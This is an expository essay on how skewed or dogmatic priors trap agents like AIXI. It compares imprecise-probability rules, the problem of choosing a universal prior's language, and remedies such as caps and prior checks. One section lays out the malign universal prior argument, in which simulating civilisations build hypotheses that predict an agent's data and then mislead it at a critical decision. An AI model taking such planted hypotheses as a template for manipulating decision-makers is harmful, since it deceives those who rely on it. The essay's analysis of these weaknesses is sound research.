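The two methods treat small probabilities in opposite ways. A threshold of 10⁻⁹ reduces a 10⁻¹⁰ probability of Heaven to zero, whereas a contamination class lets it rise to about c. Allowing that rise helps an agent that is wrong about Heaven, but it also helps muggers. Suppose a more sceptical Pascal gives the mugger only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of delivering 10¹⁸ happy days. The offer is worth 0.01 of a day, so he keeps his wallet. With any c above about 10⁻¹⁸, robust analysis would show that this decision depends on his prior. Even if his utility were bounded and the wallet were worth a millionth of the scale, a c of about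 one in a million would be enough. An agent that wants protection from both a skewed prior and muggers therefore has to restrict which hypotheses the contamination can favour.

In *Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity*, Bickel (2017) avoids choosing a class by moving all probabilities towards one half, with less reliable probabilities moving further. When there are two hypotheses, his method amounts to raising the posterior odds to the power 1/Δ, where Δ is 1 for a completely reliable model and larger for a less reliable one. He suggests 2 as a moderate default. With that value, odds of 19 to 1 for Hell become about 4.4 to 1, which lowers Hell's probability from 0.95 to 0.81 and raises Heaven's from 0.05 to 0.19. A probability of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand.

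If Δ = 2 and we measure losses as the shortfall from the better action, our agent tries the other action when the odds against Heaven are below 81 to 1, rather than only when they are below 9 to 1. If the odds are ten billion to 1, it takes the safe action unless Δ is above about 10.5. Someone still has to judge how unreliable the prior is.

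## Choosing when the probabilities are a set

The agent in the Heaven and Hell case can learn from a robust analysis that its choice depends on its prior, but it still has to act. Some philosophers and statisticians argue that an agent whose evidence does not settle a probability should have a set of probability functions as its beliefs, rather than a single prior, and should choose by a rule that works on the set. They call this approach imprecise probability.

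### A set as the state of belief

The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around the idea in a 1991 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and together represent one agent's beliefs. Given new evidence, the agent updates every member by Bayes' rule.

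The lower expectation of an action is its lowest expected utility under any member of the credal set, and the upper expectation is its highest. Suppose the agent's credal set is the contamination class with c = 0.1, so that Heaven's probability runs from 0.045 to 0.145. The safe action has an expected utility of 0.1 under every member. The other action's expected utility equals the probability of Heaven, so its lower and upper expectations are 0.045 and 0.145.

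*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) explains how Walley interprets the lower expectation as a price. Our agent would pay anything up to 0.045 for the other action's reward and, by the same reasoning, would sell it for anything above 0.145. Between those prices it is not committed to buying or selling. An agent with a single prior has one price at which it switches from buying to selling.

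The arithmetic is the same as in robust analysis, but the set means something different. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes the robust Bayesian reading, which assumes that one distribution in the set is true but the agent does not know which. For Levi and Walley, the set may have no correct member, because the evidence supports nothing more exact than the set.

An example from Daniel Ellsberg separates the two readings. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single probability function fits both. Comparing the bets by their lower expectations gives both preferences, because red has a probability of 1/3, while blue's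 could be as low as 0. Likewise, "not red" has a probability of 2/3, while that of "not blue" could be as low as 1/3.

### Three rules for choosing

Several rules tell an agent how to choose with a credal set. Three of them give different answers in the Heaven and Hell case:

- Maximin picks the action with the highest lower expectation.
- Minimax regret looks at how far an action falls short of the best action under each member. It picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.
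- E-admissibility permits any action that is best under at least one member.

| c | Probability of Heaven | Maximin | Largest regret: safe action, other action | Minimax regret | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 to 0.0975 | Safe | 0, 0.0525 | Safe | Safe only |
| 0.1 | 0.045 to 0.145 | Safe | 0.045, 0.055 | Safe | Both |
| 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.24 | Safe | 0.14, 0.06 | Other | Both |
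| 0.5 | 0.025 to 0.525 | Safe | 0.425, 0.075 | Other | Both |

Under maximin, the agent plays safe for every c. The set includes the skewed prior, which gives the other action an expectation of 0.05, so that action's lower expectation is at most 0.05. Widening the set can lower this value further but cannot raise it.

The dogmatic prior has the same hold on a maximin agent. If the contamination can be any computable environment, it can be one that never gives any reward, so the lower expectation of every policy is

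(1 − c) × its expected utility under the base prior + c × 0

Multiplying every policy's value by 1 − c does not change how the policies rank, so an agent with the dogmatic prior still follows π.

Minimax regret does make the agent switch once c is above about 0.11. Even if the prior is far worse, with Heaven's probability starting at 10⁻¹⁰, the agent switches at c = 0.2. But the agent would make the same switch if it were really in Hell and had good grounds for its probability of 0.95, so someone has to choose c with care.

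E-admissibility permits both actions once the highest probability of Heaven in the set reaches 0.1, but it does not require the agent to explore. The agent could play safe for a million rounds without breaking the rule, and it will do so if it uses maximin to choose between the permitted actions.

Maximin can also choose an action that isn't best under any probability in the set. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, and an agent must choose among six bets. One pays 2.35 for certain, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Maximin picks the certain 2.35 because it is better than the worst case of any other bet. But at every probability of heads, at least one of the other two bets has a higher expected value, because the second is worth more than 2.35 when the probability is above 0.35 and the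 third is worth more when it is below about 0.41.

### Threats and promises

Maximin evaluates each action under the probability distribution in the set that is worst for that action. A hypothesis that predicts punishment for an action lowers that action's worst case, and more weight on the hypothesis lowers it further. Hell is such a hypothesis, so an agent that uses maximin to be cautious about its prior ends up relying on the part of the prior that is wrong.

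A bad hypothesis can also predict a reward. Suppose the prior gives Heaven 0.95 and Hell 0.05, and the agent is really in Hell. An agent that uses only that prior takes the other action at once and ruins itself. Maximin helps the agent here, because the set includes distributions that give Heaven a probability below 0.95. But the lowest probability of Heaven in the set is 0.95 × (1 − c), which is below 0.1 only if c is above about 0.89.

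The next table compares the two cases. It includes maximax, the optimistic counterpart of maximin, which picks the action with the highest upper expectation.

| Rule | Hell has weight 0.95, agent is in Heaven | Heaven has weight 0.95, agent is in Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never corrects the choice | Corrects it if c is above 0.89 |
| Minimax regret | Corrects it if c is above 0.11 | Never corrects it |
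| E-admissibility | Permits the right action if c is above 0.053 | Permits the right action if c is above 0.89 |
| Maximax | Corrects it if c is above 0.053 | Never corrects it |

Playing safe is easier to justify when the prior gives Heaven a lower probability. If that probability is only 0.15, maximin makes the agent play safe once c is above one third. Minimax regret still does not, because the agent could lose at most 0.1 by trying the other action but could miss out on much more by playing safe.

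### Pascal offers a range

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) rewrite Bostrom's dialogue so that Pascal declines to give a single probability of receiving the promised reward. The mugger says that a range will do, and Pascal gives one from "infinitesimally above zero" to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger asks for a nonzero lower bound. Pascal refuses, because the mugger could then promise a reward so extravagant that its real probability was below the bound.

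Pascal is right to refuse, because if he named 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could promise 10³¹ happy days, which would be worth at least 10 days under every member of Pascal's set. The wallet is worth one day, so he would pay under all three rules.

If the set of probabilities has no positive lower bound, the rules differ on Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ days. Under maximin Pascal keeps his wallet, since in the worst case he would give it up for almost nothing. Under minimax regret he pays, because paying is at most 1 util worse in expectation than refusing, while refusing could be 99 utils worse than paying. E-admissibility permits either choice. But if the mugger threatens to take 10¹⁸ happy days away from Pascal unless he pays, Pascal also pays under maximin, because the expected loss from refusing could be as high as 100 utils and the wallet is worth only 1.

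Hiller and Hasan's own solution is to argue that some other stranger is just as likely to reward Pascal for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel out. This argument does not use the range. It needs a single probability for each possibility, or at least two probabilities that always match. If each could lie anywhere in its own range, the difference between them would have a range too, and under maximin the choice would still depend on the worst end of it.

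### Sets that never learn

So far the agent has had no useful evidence. Suppose it again sees the coin that has two heads in Heaven and is fair in Hell. With c = 0.1, two tosses that land heads raise the range for Heaven from 0.045–0.145 to about 0.16–0.40. Every member of the set now favours the other action, so all three rules agree. After ten heads, the range is 0.98–0.99.

With a wide enough set, this never happens. Suppose the agent's set includes every probability for Heaven strictly between 0 and 1. Ten heads multiply the odds of Heaven by 1,024 under each member, but some members started with odds so low that Heaven is still improbable. The range therefore remains 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A maximin agent with this set plays safe forever, whereas an agent with the original skewed prior would, after two tosses, find the other action better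 than playing safe forever.

Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that narrowing the starting range is not enough to prevent this. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, requires every member to give heads a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. One member started with a probability of 0.778 and as much confidence as 7,000 heads in 9,000 earlier tosses would justify. Its new probability for heads is

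(7,000 + 500) ÷ (9,000 + 1,000) = 0.75

For every value in the starting range, the set contains a probability function that changes very little in response to the evidence and gives that value after updating. The final range is therefore at least as wide as the starting range.

Vallinder criticizes the philosopher James Joyce's version of the theory, in which the set should include every probability function that the evidence allows. An agent that starts with no evidence would then have the widest possible range of probabilities for any claim that its later evidence does not logically prove or refute. Joyce accepts inertia in the coin example, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the coin also does not know how the tosses should change their opinion. Vallinder answers that such ignorance would extend to nearly everything.

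Walley thought total ignorance a trivial state from which no one should expect to learn much, and said that people can learn from evidence if they start with a set almost as wide. One way to get such a set is to limit how strongly its members resist new evidence. If no member's starting estimate carries more weight than ten earlier tosses would, then 500 heads in 1,000 tosses narrow the range for the probability of heads to between 0.495 and 0.505. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, constrains the set as a whole instead of each member. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

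These replies show that an agent with a credal set can learn if someone chooses the set well. But Vallinder points out that excluding members for any such reason goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's objection to single priors.

### Dropping a dogmatic member

Another option is to start with a wide set and discard members that gave the evidence too low a probability. Vallinder considers a version with a fixed threshold. Suppose the agent's set includes every probability for Heaven, the threshold is 0.1, and the coin lands heads ten times. The remaining members all started with a probability for Heaven above about 0.099 and now give it more than 0.99, so the maximin agent is free to leave.

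One drawback of the rule is that the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose a member of the set gives event A a probability of 0.5, event B 0.15, and both together 0.025. If the agent learns B first, A then has a probability of about 0.17, and the agent keeps the member. If the agent learns A first, B then has a probability of only 0.05, and the agent discards the member. Another drawback is that the set could be empty after enough improbable events.

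Without the coin, however, the rule cannot help our agent. Giacomini and colleagues note that when every prior in a class gives the data the same probability, every updating rule produces the same set. This applies to our agent while it plays safe, and to an agent that follows π with both the dogmatic prior and the ordinary universal prior in its set. Any reason to drop the dogmatic prior must therefore be something other than how well it predicted.

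### Passing up a sure gain

Credal sets also cause trouble when an agent makes several choices in a row. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

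Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single probability for rain takes at least one of them, because A is worth taking below 60% and B is worth taking above 40%. But for the agent with the range, each bet is good under some probabilities in the range and bad under others. E-admissibility permits the agent to refuse A and then B, so the agent can end up with nothing. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities.

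He considers having the agent bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. That would prevent the agent from refusing both bets, but he finds it odd that evidence too vague to determine a probability should determine an exact price. The objection also applies to minimax regret in the Heaven and Hell case, because following that rule there amounts to acting on the midpoint. At c = 0.1 the midpoint is 0.095, just too low for the agent to try the other action, and at c = 0.2 it is 0.14.

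Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The encyclopedia reports that they see nothing wrong with a rule that merely permits refusing both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximin instead. A maximin agent that thinks ahead knows that if it takes A, it will want B to remove the risk of a loss, and that if it refuses A, it will refuse B. So it takes both and gains $5. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that maximin escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

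Even if Elga is right, precise probabilities do not protect against a skewed prior. The agent stuck in Heaven assigns a precise probability of 0.05 to being there, and it would never refuse both of Elga's bets.

### When evidence widens the range

Dilation, in which evidence widens a range of probabilities, could make an agent want to avoid information. We can adapt the philosopher Roger White's painted-coin puzzle about dilation to the Heaven and Hell case. Suppose the agent has good evidence that Heaven's probability is exactly 0.5, so it plans to take the other action. A light is about to turn green or red. One colour means Heaven and the other means Hell, but the agent has no idea which is which, so its probability that green means Heaven ranges from 0 to 1.

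Once the agent sees whether the light is green or red, the probability of Heaven goes from exactly 0.5 to the probability that this colour means Heaven, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The other action's lower expectation drops from 0.5 to 0, so a maximin agent will play safe whichever colour it sees. Knowing this in advance, it would give up nearly 0.4 per round to avoid looking at the light.

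Defenders of imprecise probability reply that the light is relevant evidence. Someone 90% sure that green meant Heaven would be right to become hopeful on seeing green, and someone 90% sure of the opposite would be right to become afraid. The range widens because the credal set contains both opinions, but the maximin agent still loses 0.4 per round by looking. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared maximin with E-admissibility and argued for E-admissibility in sequential decisions. Under E-admissibility, the agent may still take the other action after seeing the light, but it may also play safe.

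### Universal agents with imprecise beliefs

AIXI can be described in terms of credal sets. Some programs it considers eventually stop producing percepts, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting it as ignorance, which allows any way of distributing it over the possible futures. The resulting probability distributions form a credal set. The Choquet integral, a standard way of computing expected utility with such beliefs, equals the lowest expected utility in that set, by a theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Wyeth and Hutter prove that when the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives exactly AIXI's usual values, because the worst thing that could follow is no reward forever.

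When the lowest reward is above 0, the agent's choice can depend on whether an ending means death or ignorance. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. Each round counts half as much as the one before. If an ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the agent prefers action 1. If an ending means ignorance, and rewards can only be 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per round. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

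This kind of imprecision does not reduce the influence of a bad hypothesis. In the Heaven and Hell case, neither program ever stops, so no probability is missing and the set contains only the skewed prior. Wyeth and Hutter also say that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is designed to judge each policy by its worst result across a set of probable environments. It builds the set by adding environments in order of posterior weight, starting with the highest, until their total weight exceeds a chosen level β. With β = 0.9, our agent would keep only Hell, which has a weight of 0.95. With β = 0.96, it would also keep Heaven, but Hell would still be the worst case for the other action. Like Mentee, the paper's agent can also hand control to a mentor.

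Peter Sunehag and Hutter chose optimism instead. They object to the usual Bayesian approach because an arbitrary choice of prior substantially influences the outcome (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015). Their earlier paper, *Optimistic AIXI*, gives AIXI several priors at once, which they say makes the choice of programming language less arbitrary. A single dogmatic prior in the set is enough to make a maximin agent play safe, but an optimistic agent will still try the other action if one of its priors is sensible. However, one prior that overestimates an action's reward is enough to lead the optimistic agent into Hell.

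*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally in any finite class of deterministic environments. Like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, this one does not help an agent that is permanently stuck in Hell.

The theory of infra-Bayesianism keeps the pessimism of maximin but changes how the agent updates. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that each member of the theory's sets has an offset as well as probabilities. When the agent learns something, the offset records what the agent's plan would have earned if it had learned something else.

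This solves the problem with the light. Let x be the probability that green means Heaven, and suppose the agent plans to take the other action whichever colour it sees. If the light turns green, the other action contributes 0.5x, the probability of green and Heaven together. The offset is 0.5(1 − x), the reward that the plan would have earned after red. The two add up to 0.5 for every x. Playing safe after green would contribute 0.05 plus the same offset, a total of only 0.05 in the worst case, where x = 1. The agent therefore carries out its plan and has no reason to avoid the light. But with the original credal set it would still play safe, because it judges actions by their worst case.

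Other work studies whether agents can learn when the hypotheses are imprecise. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between options, such as slot machines. Each hypothesis gives every option a credal set instead of a single distribution, and the aim is to guarantee low regret whichever hypothesis is true. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) also requires the agent to learn the credal set, and compares the agent's performance with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis.

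Under this standard, it matters whether the agent's ignorance is represented within one hypothesis or split between several. Suppose Hell is not permanent, so the agent can try the other action and go back. If it has one hypothesis, under which the other action could give any reward from 0 to 1, the worst-case value of that action is 0. Playing safe forever then meets the standard perfectly, even in Heaven. If the agent instead has two hypotheses, one where the other action always gives a reward of 1 and one where it always gives 0, it has to do well under both, which requires trying the other action.

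## Choosing a better prior

In the 2015 discussion, the reader who rejected a probability threshold wanted "a principled way of choosing the prior" instead. This would be the most direct remedy for the agent in the Heaven and Hell case. If its prior gave Heaven a probability above 0.1, the agent would try the other action in the first round and learn where it is. AIXI's prior depends on a programming language, so the reader was in effect asking for a principled way of choosing the language.

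### How much the language can change

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. Let K_U(ν) and K_V(ν) be the lengths of the shortest programs for environment ν in languages U and V. Then there is a constant c, the same for every environment, such that

|K_U(ν) − K_V(ν)| ≤ c

The constant is at most the length of the longer interpreter between the two languages.

The odds between two environments can change by more than a factor of 2^c. If V makes Hell's program c bits shorter and Heaven's c bits longer, the odds shift by a factor of 4^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same 4^c limit for the weight of a single environment when the weights must sum to 1, and acknowledges that such constants may be large. Even with c = 2, an agent that considers Heaven and Hell equally probable in one language could have odds of 16 to 1 for Hell in another, and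 play safe forever. With c = 200, the odds could be about 10¹²⁰ to 1.

Mathematicians usually ignore the constant by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) likewise restricts its theory's predictions to those that don't depend on the machine. An agent can't restrict itself this way, because it has to act in every round, and whether it should take the other action depends on the machine.

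Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the choice of language matters only for short sequences of data. For any short sequence, some language predicts whatever continuation we like, but predictions depend less on the language as the sequence grows. They suggest putting existing knowledge, possibly the whole of science, before the data so that the sequence is never short. This would help our agent if that knowledge included a record of someone taking the other action. Length alone is not enough, because a record of a million safe rounds leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

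Neth raises a difficulty even for an agent that only makes predictions. No computer can calculate a universal prior, so a real agent has to use a computable approximation. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. To construct one, we calculate at each step which bit is more probable under the prior, and write down the other. The prior never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its probability for the whole sequence shrinks to zero. A different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Two forecasters with different approximations can therefore disagree forever, even though they see the same data.

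### Would any ordinary language do?

One participant in the 2015 discussion thought that an ordinary language such as C++, with nothing strange added, should avoid the problem. Another shared the instinct that only a language designed to cause the problem would cause it. They agreed that this was not a proof.

There is an informal reason to think they were right. A program for Hell has to track whether the agent has ever taken the other action, and a program for Heaven does not, so Heaven's program would be shorter in most languages. If Hell were not permanent, the two programs would differ only in the reward for the other action, and their weights would be about equal. In general, an environment that punishes some departure from a policy has a counterpart that rewards that departure and has a program of about the same length. But AIXI sums over infinitely many environments, and nobody has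 shown that the punishments and rewards balance in any particular language, while a bias of four bits towards Hell is enough to trap our agent.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* briefly mentions a method, devised by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, for making a prior "symmetric", so that each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. Our agent would still get stuck taking the safe action. In the mirror images of Heaven and Hell, the safe action gives 0.9 instead of 0.1, so the agent does best to start with it and find out whether it is in a mirror image. When it receives 0.1, it rules out both mirror images, and the odds of Hell to Heaven are 19 to 1 again.

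Another participant took Leike and Hutter's Corollary 14 to imply that the problem arises for every choice of language, not just a few badly designed ones, so that even a computable adversary could defeat AIXI. The corollary does apply to AIXI in every language, but Leike and Hutter get this result by rigging the intelligence test against the agent's first action, without changing its prior. The agent scores badly because it walks into a trap it had no reason to expect, whereas a dogmatic prior harms an agent by making it fear a trap that doesn't exist.

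The participant was right that a computable adversary could set such a trap. But it could do the same to any agent whose first action it can predict, however good the agent's prior, so Corollary 14 does not show that ordinary languages produce skewed priors. Neither does the theorem about the dogmatic prior, which establishes only that, for each computable policy, some language produces such a prior. Orseau's result that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments holds for every language, and would have better supported the participant's pessimism.

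### The search for a natural machine

To prove that ordinary languages are safe, we would first have to define "ordinary". Müller tried to do this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) for universal computers, which are equivalent to languages for this purpose. He begins with an extreme example. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and write down the results. On a normal machine, the shortest program that prints them is almost certainly about a million bits long. We can then build a second machine that prints those results when given the one-bit program 0. If a program starts with 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the first machine would. The second machine is still universal, but it gives the results a probability of more than one half.

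Running the normal machine's programs on the strange one takes one extra bit, and the reverse takes about a million. Müller's idea was that strange machines are hard to imitate. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer. After each bit, the computer behaves like some other computer, so the bits produce a random walk among machines, which he restricted to universal ones. The walk should reach natural machines more often than strange ones. If the proportion of time it spends at each machine converged, those proportions could be used to weight an average over all the machines, giving a prior that did not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

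Unfortunately, the proportions never settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. The walk moves from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i), and the product of these probabilities is about 0.29. A walk that starts on the chain therefore has at least about a 29% chance of following it forever.

A second proof suggests that the problem isn't limited to this method. If we rename the outputs of every machine by the same rule, for example by swapping all the zeros and ones, the machines imitate one another just as before. The method would therefore have to give a string the same probability as every string we could rename it to. There are infinitely many of these, so each would get probability zero. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable proportions, but renaming turns any such set into another that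 is equally natural. Müller concludes that all attempts to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, because people can always encode the same things as strings in different ways. In our example, a renaming could give Hell's short code to Heaven, and we would have no mathematical reason to prefer either version.

Leike and Hutter consider a more modest requirement, that the agent's language and some reference language have short interpreters for each other. This would exclude Müller's strange machine, but it would still allow some dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, an interpreter for the reference language takes only 7 bits on the dogmatic machine. The interpreter in the other direction needs little more than a description of the policy π, which is short for a policy such as "always do nothing". Leike and Hutter also point out that someone would still have to choose the reference language.

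More recent proposals also leave a choice open. Averaging over languages does not remove this choice, because *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that mixtures over all universal machines produce the same class of priors as single machines. The result then depends on how much weight each machine gets. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine as a Schelling point, a choice that people make because they expect others to make it. This would make their results comparable, but the results might all share the same bias. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine, and measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. To use this measure, our agent would have to know the physics of its universe, but it does not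 even know whether it is in Heaven or Hell.

### Could a natural prior be skewed too?

Suppose that someone did find a natural language. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a universal prior might still give great weight to hypotheses designed to mislead the people who use it. The argument has drawn many responses, including *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), whose author says it never made sense to him. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out in detail. Its main steps are these:

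1. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that simulates an entire universe can be shorter than one that simulates a single planet, because the universe may have simple laws and a simple beginning.
2. Some very short programs create universes where intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. He guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading off some output could take about 16 bytes, and allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes in general.
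3. Some of the inhabitants realise that their universe is one of the hypotheses in a universal prior. By controlling its output, they can influence anyone who makes decisions with that prior.
4. They simulate worlds where someone is about to make an important decision this way, and output what that person would observe. Their universe then predicts the person's data as well as the true hypothesis does, so the data do not count against it.
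5. When the important decision comes, they change the output to get the decision they want.

Xu argues that the extra universe adds little to the length of the hypothesis, although this seems a very roundabout way of predicting anything. The true hypothesis also has to specify whose observations it is predicting. He guesses that the person's data contain at least a million bytes about the situation, including the facts that the person uses a universal prior, which version it is and that the decision is important. The 10 to 1,000 bytes needed for another universe are few by comparison. The simulators also gain by ignoring everyone who is not in this situation. Xu estimates that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on users of suitable languages, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions, for a total of 30 to 40 bits.

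The simulators could create the Heaven and Hell case deliberately, by simulating Hell for an agent they wanted to act cautiously. If the program for their universe were 5 bits shorter than the program for Heaven, the odds would be 32 to 1 in their favour, even if nobody had tampered with the language.

### Objections to the malign prior

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then starts to mislead need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because it contains no instruction to mislead. It describes only a simple universe, whose inhabitants decide for themselves when to interfere. Xu also considers the objection that the inhabitants might find it hard to control any output that is simple to specify, such as the state of a cell at the very beginning, before life has evolved. But the true hypothesis has a similar disadvantage, since a person's observations are not the simplest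 thing to read off from our universe either.

Simulating other universes would take a lot of computing power, which the simulators might prefer to use for something else. Xu answers that one set of calculations could influence many universes, and that some civilisations would have computing power to spare. Rival simulators might also want opposite things, so that their influences cancel out. But weights fall exponentially with program length, so the simplest civilisation interested in a given decision could outweigh the rest. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations could take turns, each interfering with a probability of 1%.

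These replies answer some obvious objections to the argument, but its numbers are still guesses. Nobody has compared the lengths of a program for such a universe and a program for the truth, and in our example a difference of a few bits determines the outcome.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought that if a universal prior gave the simulators' hypothesis substantial weight, then we should too, so the prior would not be skewed. He now thinks the prior leaves out our knowledge that anything that makes predictions about a universe is part of that universe, running on a brain or a computer. Without this knowledge, data from the inside of a star are a perfectly normal possibility. The true hypothesis therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from, say, a robot's sensors. The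 simulators' hypothesis needs few of these bits, because the simulators are interested only in decision makers. Wyeth does not know whether this saving outweighs the bits needed to describe the simulators' universe.

He still doubts that the attack would work, because it needs so much to go right:

- The simulators' universe has to be simple, have plenty of computing power and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes extra bits.
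- The simulators have to care about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals.
- The agent's own universe has to be computable and preferably simple.
- The agent has to be able to work out what the simulators want.

Wyeth also expects the agent to learn. The simulators would interfere at moments with short descriptions, and few moments have them. Fewer than 1,024, for example, have descriptions shorter than ten bits. As time passes without interference, the hypothesis loses weight, though very slowly. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

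The point about learning assumes that the simulators would interfere regardless of what the agent did. If they punish only departures from a policy, an agent that follows the policy never sees a predicted punishment fail to occur, so the hypothesis about them keeps its weight.

### Changing the prior to keep simulators out

Xu discusses two changes to the prior. A speed prior penalises running time, so it gives less weight to programs that run long enough for a civilisation to evolve and simulate other worlds. But a fast program might still contain a fast civilisation, or find and run a misleading program. The other change lets precise historical data determine which machine the agent uses. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history before they could tell which prior to influence. This might deter them, unless they can simulate the history with little computation or share the work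 with others.

A reviewer commenting on Xu's post argues that such changes miss the source of the problem. The reviewer says an agent is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions, and it can reason well enough to work out what simulators might do. An agent with a speed prior could meet all three conditions. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) also argues that Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" in the argument. If these critics are right, finding a natural language would not remove the danger.

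*Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* lists properties that a prior should have if other agents may be trying to exploit it. The prior should match the universal prior when there is no adversary, and severely penalise attacks by adversaries less intelligent than the agent. The list allows an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary to look like no attack at all, and it includes no formula for the prior. One commenter suggests making the prior for a bet inversely proportional to its expected value, much like the leverage penalty, which has no effect at ordinary stakes.

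### Capping the weight of a hypothesis

A much simpler fix is to limit the prior weight of any single hypothesis. With a cap of 0.5, Hell's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and Heaven gets the rest. The other action is then worth 0.5, so the agent tries it and discovers Heaven. A cap would have helped John too. If his prior probability of illness had been 0.5 instead of 0.975, one negative test would have lowered it to 0.05, and he would have refused treatment.

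The cap also weakens the dogmatic prior. The environment that punishes departures from π gets half the weight, and the ordinary mixture ξ gets the rest. The agent therefore departs from π whenever some alternative has more than twice π's expected reward under ξ.

But a cap, like a threshold, fails when the prior divides hell into many hypotheses with small weights. Suppose the prior contains 19 hells with a weight of 0.05 each, which differ only in what the agent sees while it receives no reward. None of them exceeds the cap, so Heaven stays at 0.05 and the agent plays safe. A lower cap would not help. The weights of the 20 hypotheses must sum to 1, so the cap cannot go below 0.05, and a cap of 0.05 changes nothing.

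Some high weights are also justified. If the 0.95 came from reliable reports that the other action had ruined people, a cap of 0.5 would send the agent into a real Hell. The cap should therefore apply only to weights that no evidence supports, so the agent would need to record where its probabilities came from. It could then apply the cap at the start and let evidence raise a hypothesis's weight above it.

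### Checking the prior against the data

Statisticians can test a prior without first deciding what a good one looks like. A prior implies a probability for every possible set of data. In 1980, George Box proposed adding up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the one observed. A small total suggests a problem with the model or the prior. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov refined the check to focus on the prior by first reducing the data to the part that bears on which hypothesis is true.

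John's three negative tests had a probability of about 2.2% under his prior. The only less probable result was two negatives and one positive, at about 1.0%. These probabilities add up to 3.2%, which is low enough by the usual 5% standard to make him question his prior.

The refinement matters if our agent can watch the coin that has two heads in Heaven and is fair in Hell. Suppose Heaven's prior is only 10⁻¹⁰ and the first five tosses are heads. Box's original check, applied to the full sequence of tosses, gives no warning, because no other sequence of five was more probable. Evans and Moshonov's version depends only on whether there were any tails. The prior gave a run without tails a probability of about 3%, so this check gives a warning after five tosses, whereas updating takes 34 to reverse the odds. The warning could be a false alarm, since a fair coin also lands heads five times in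 a row about 3% of the time.

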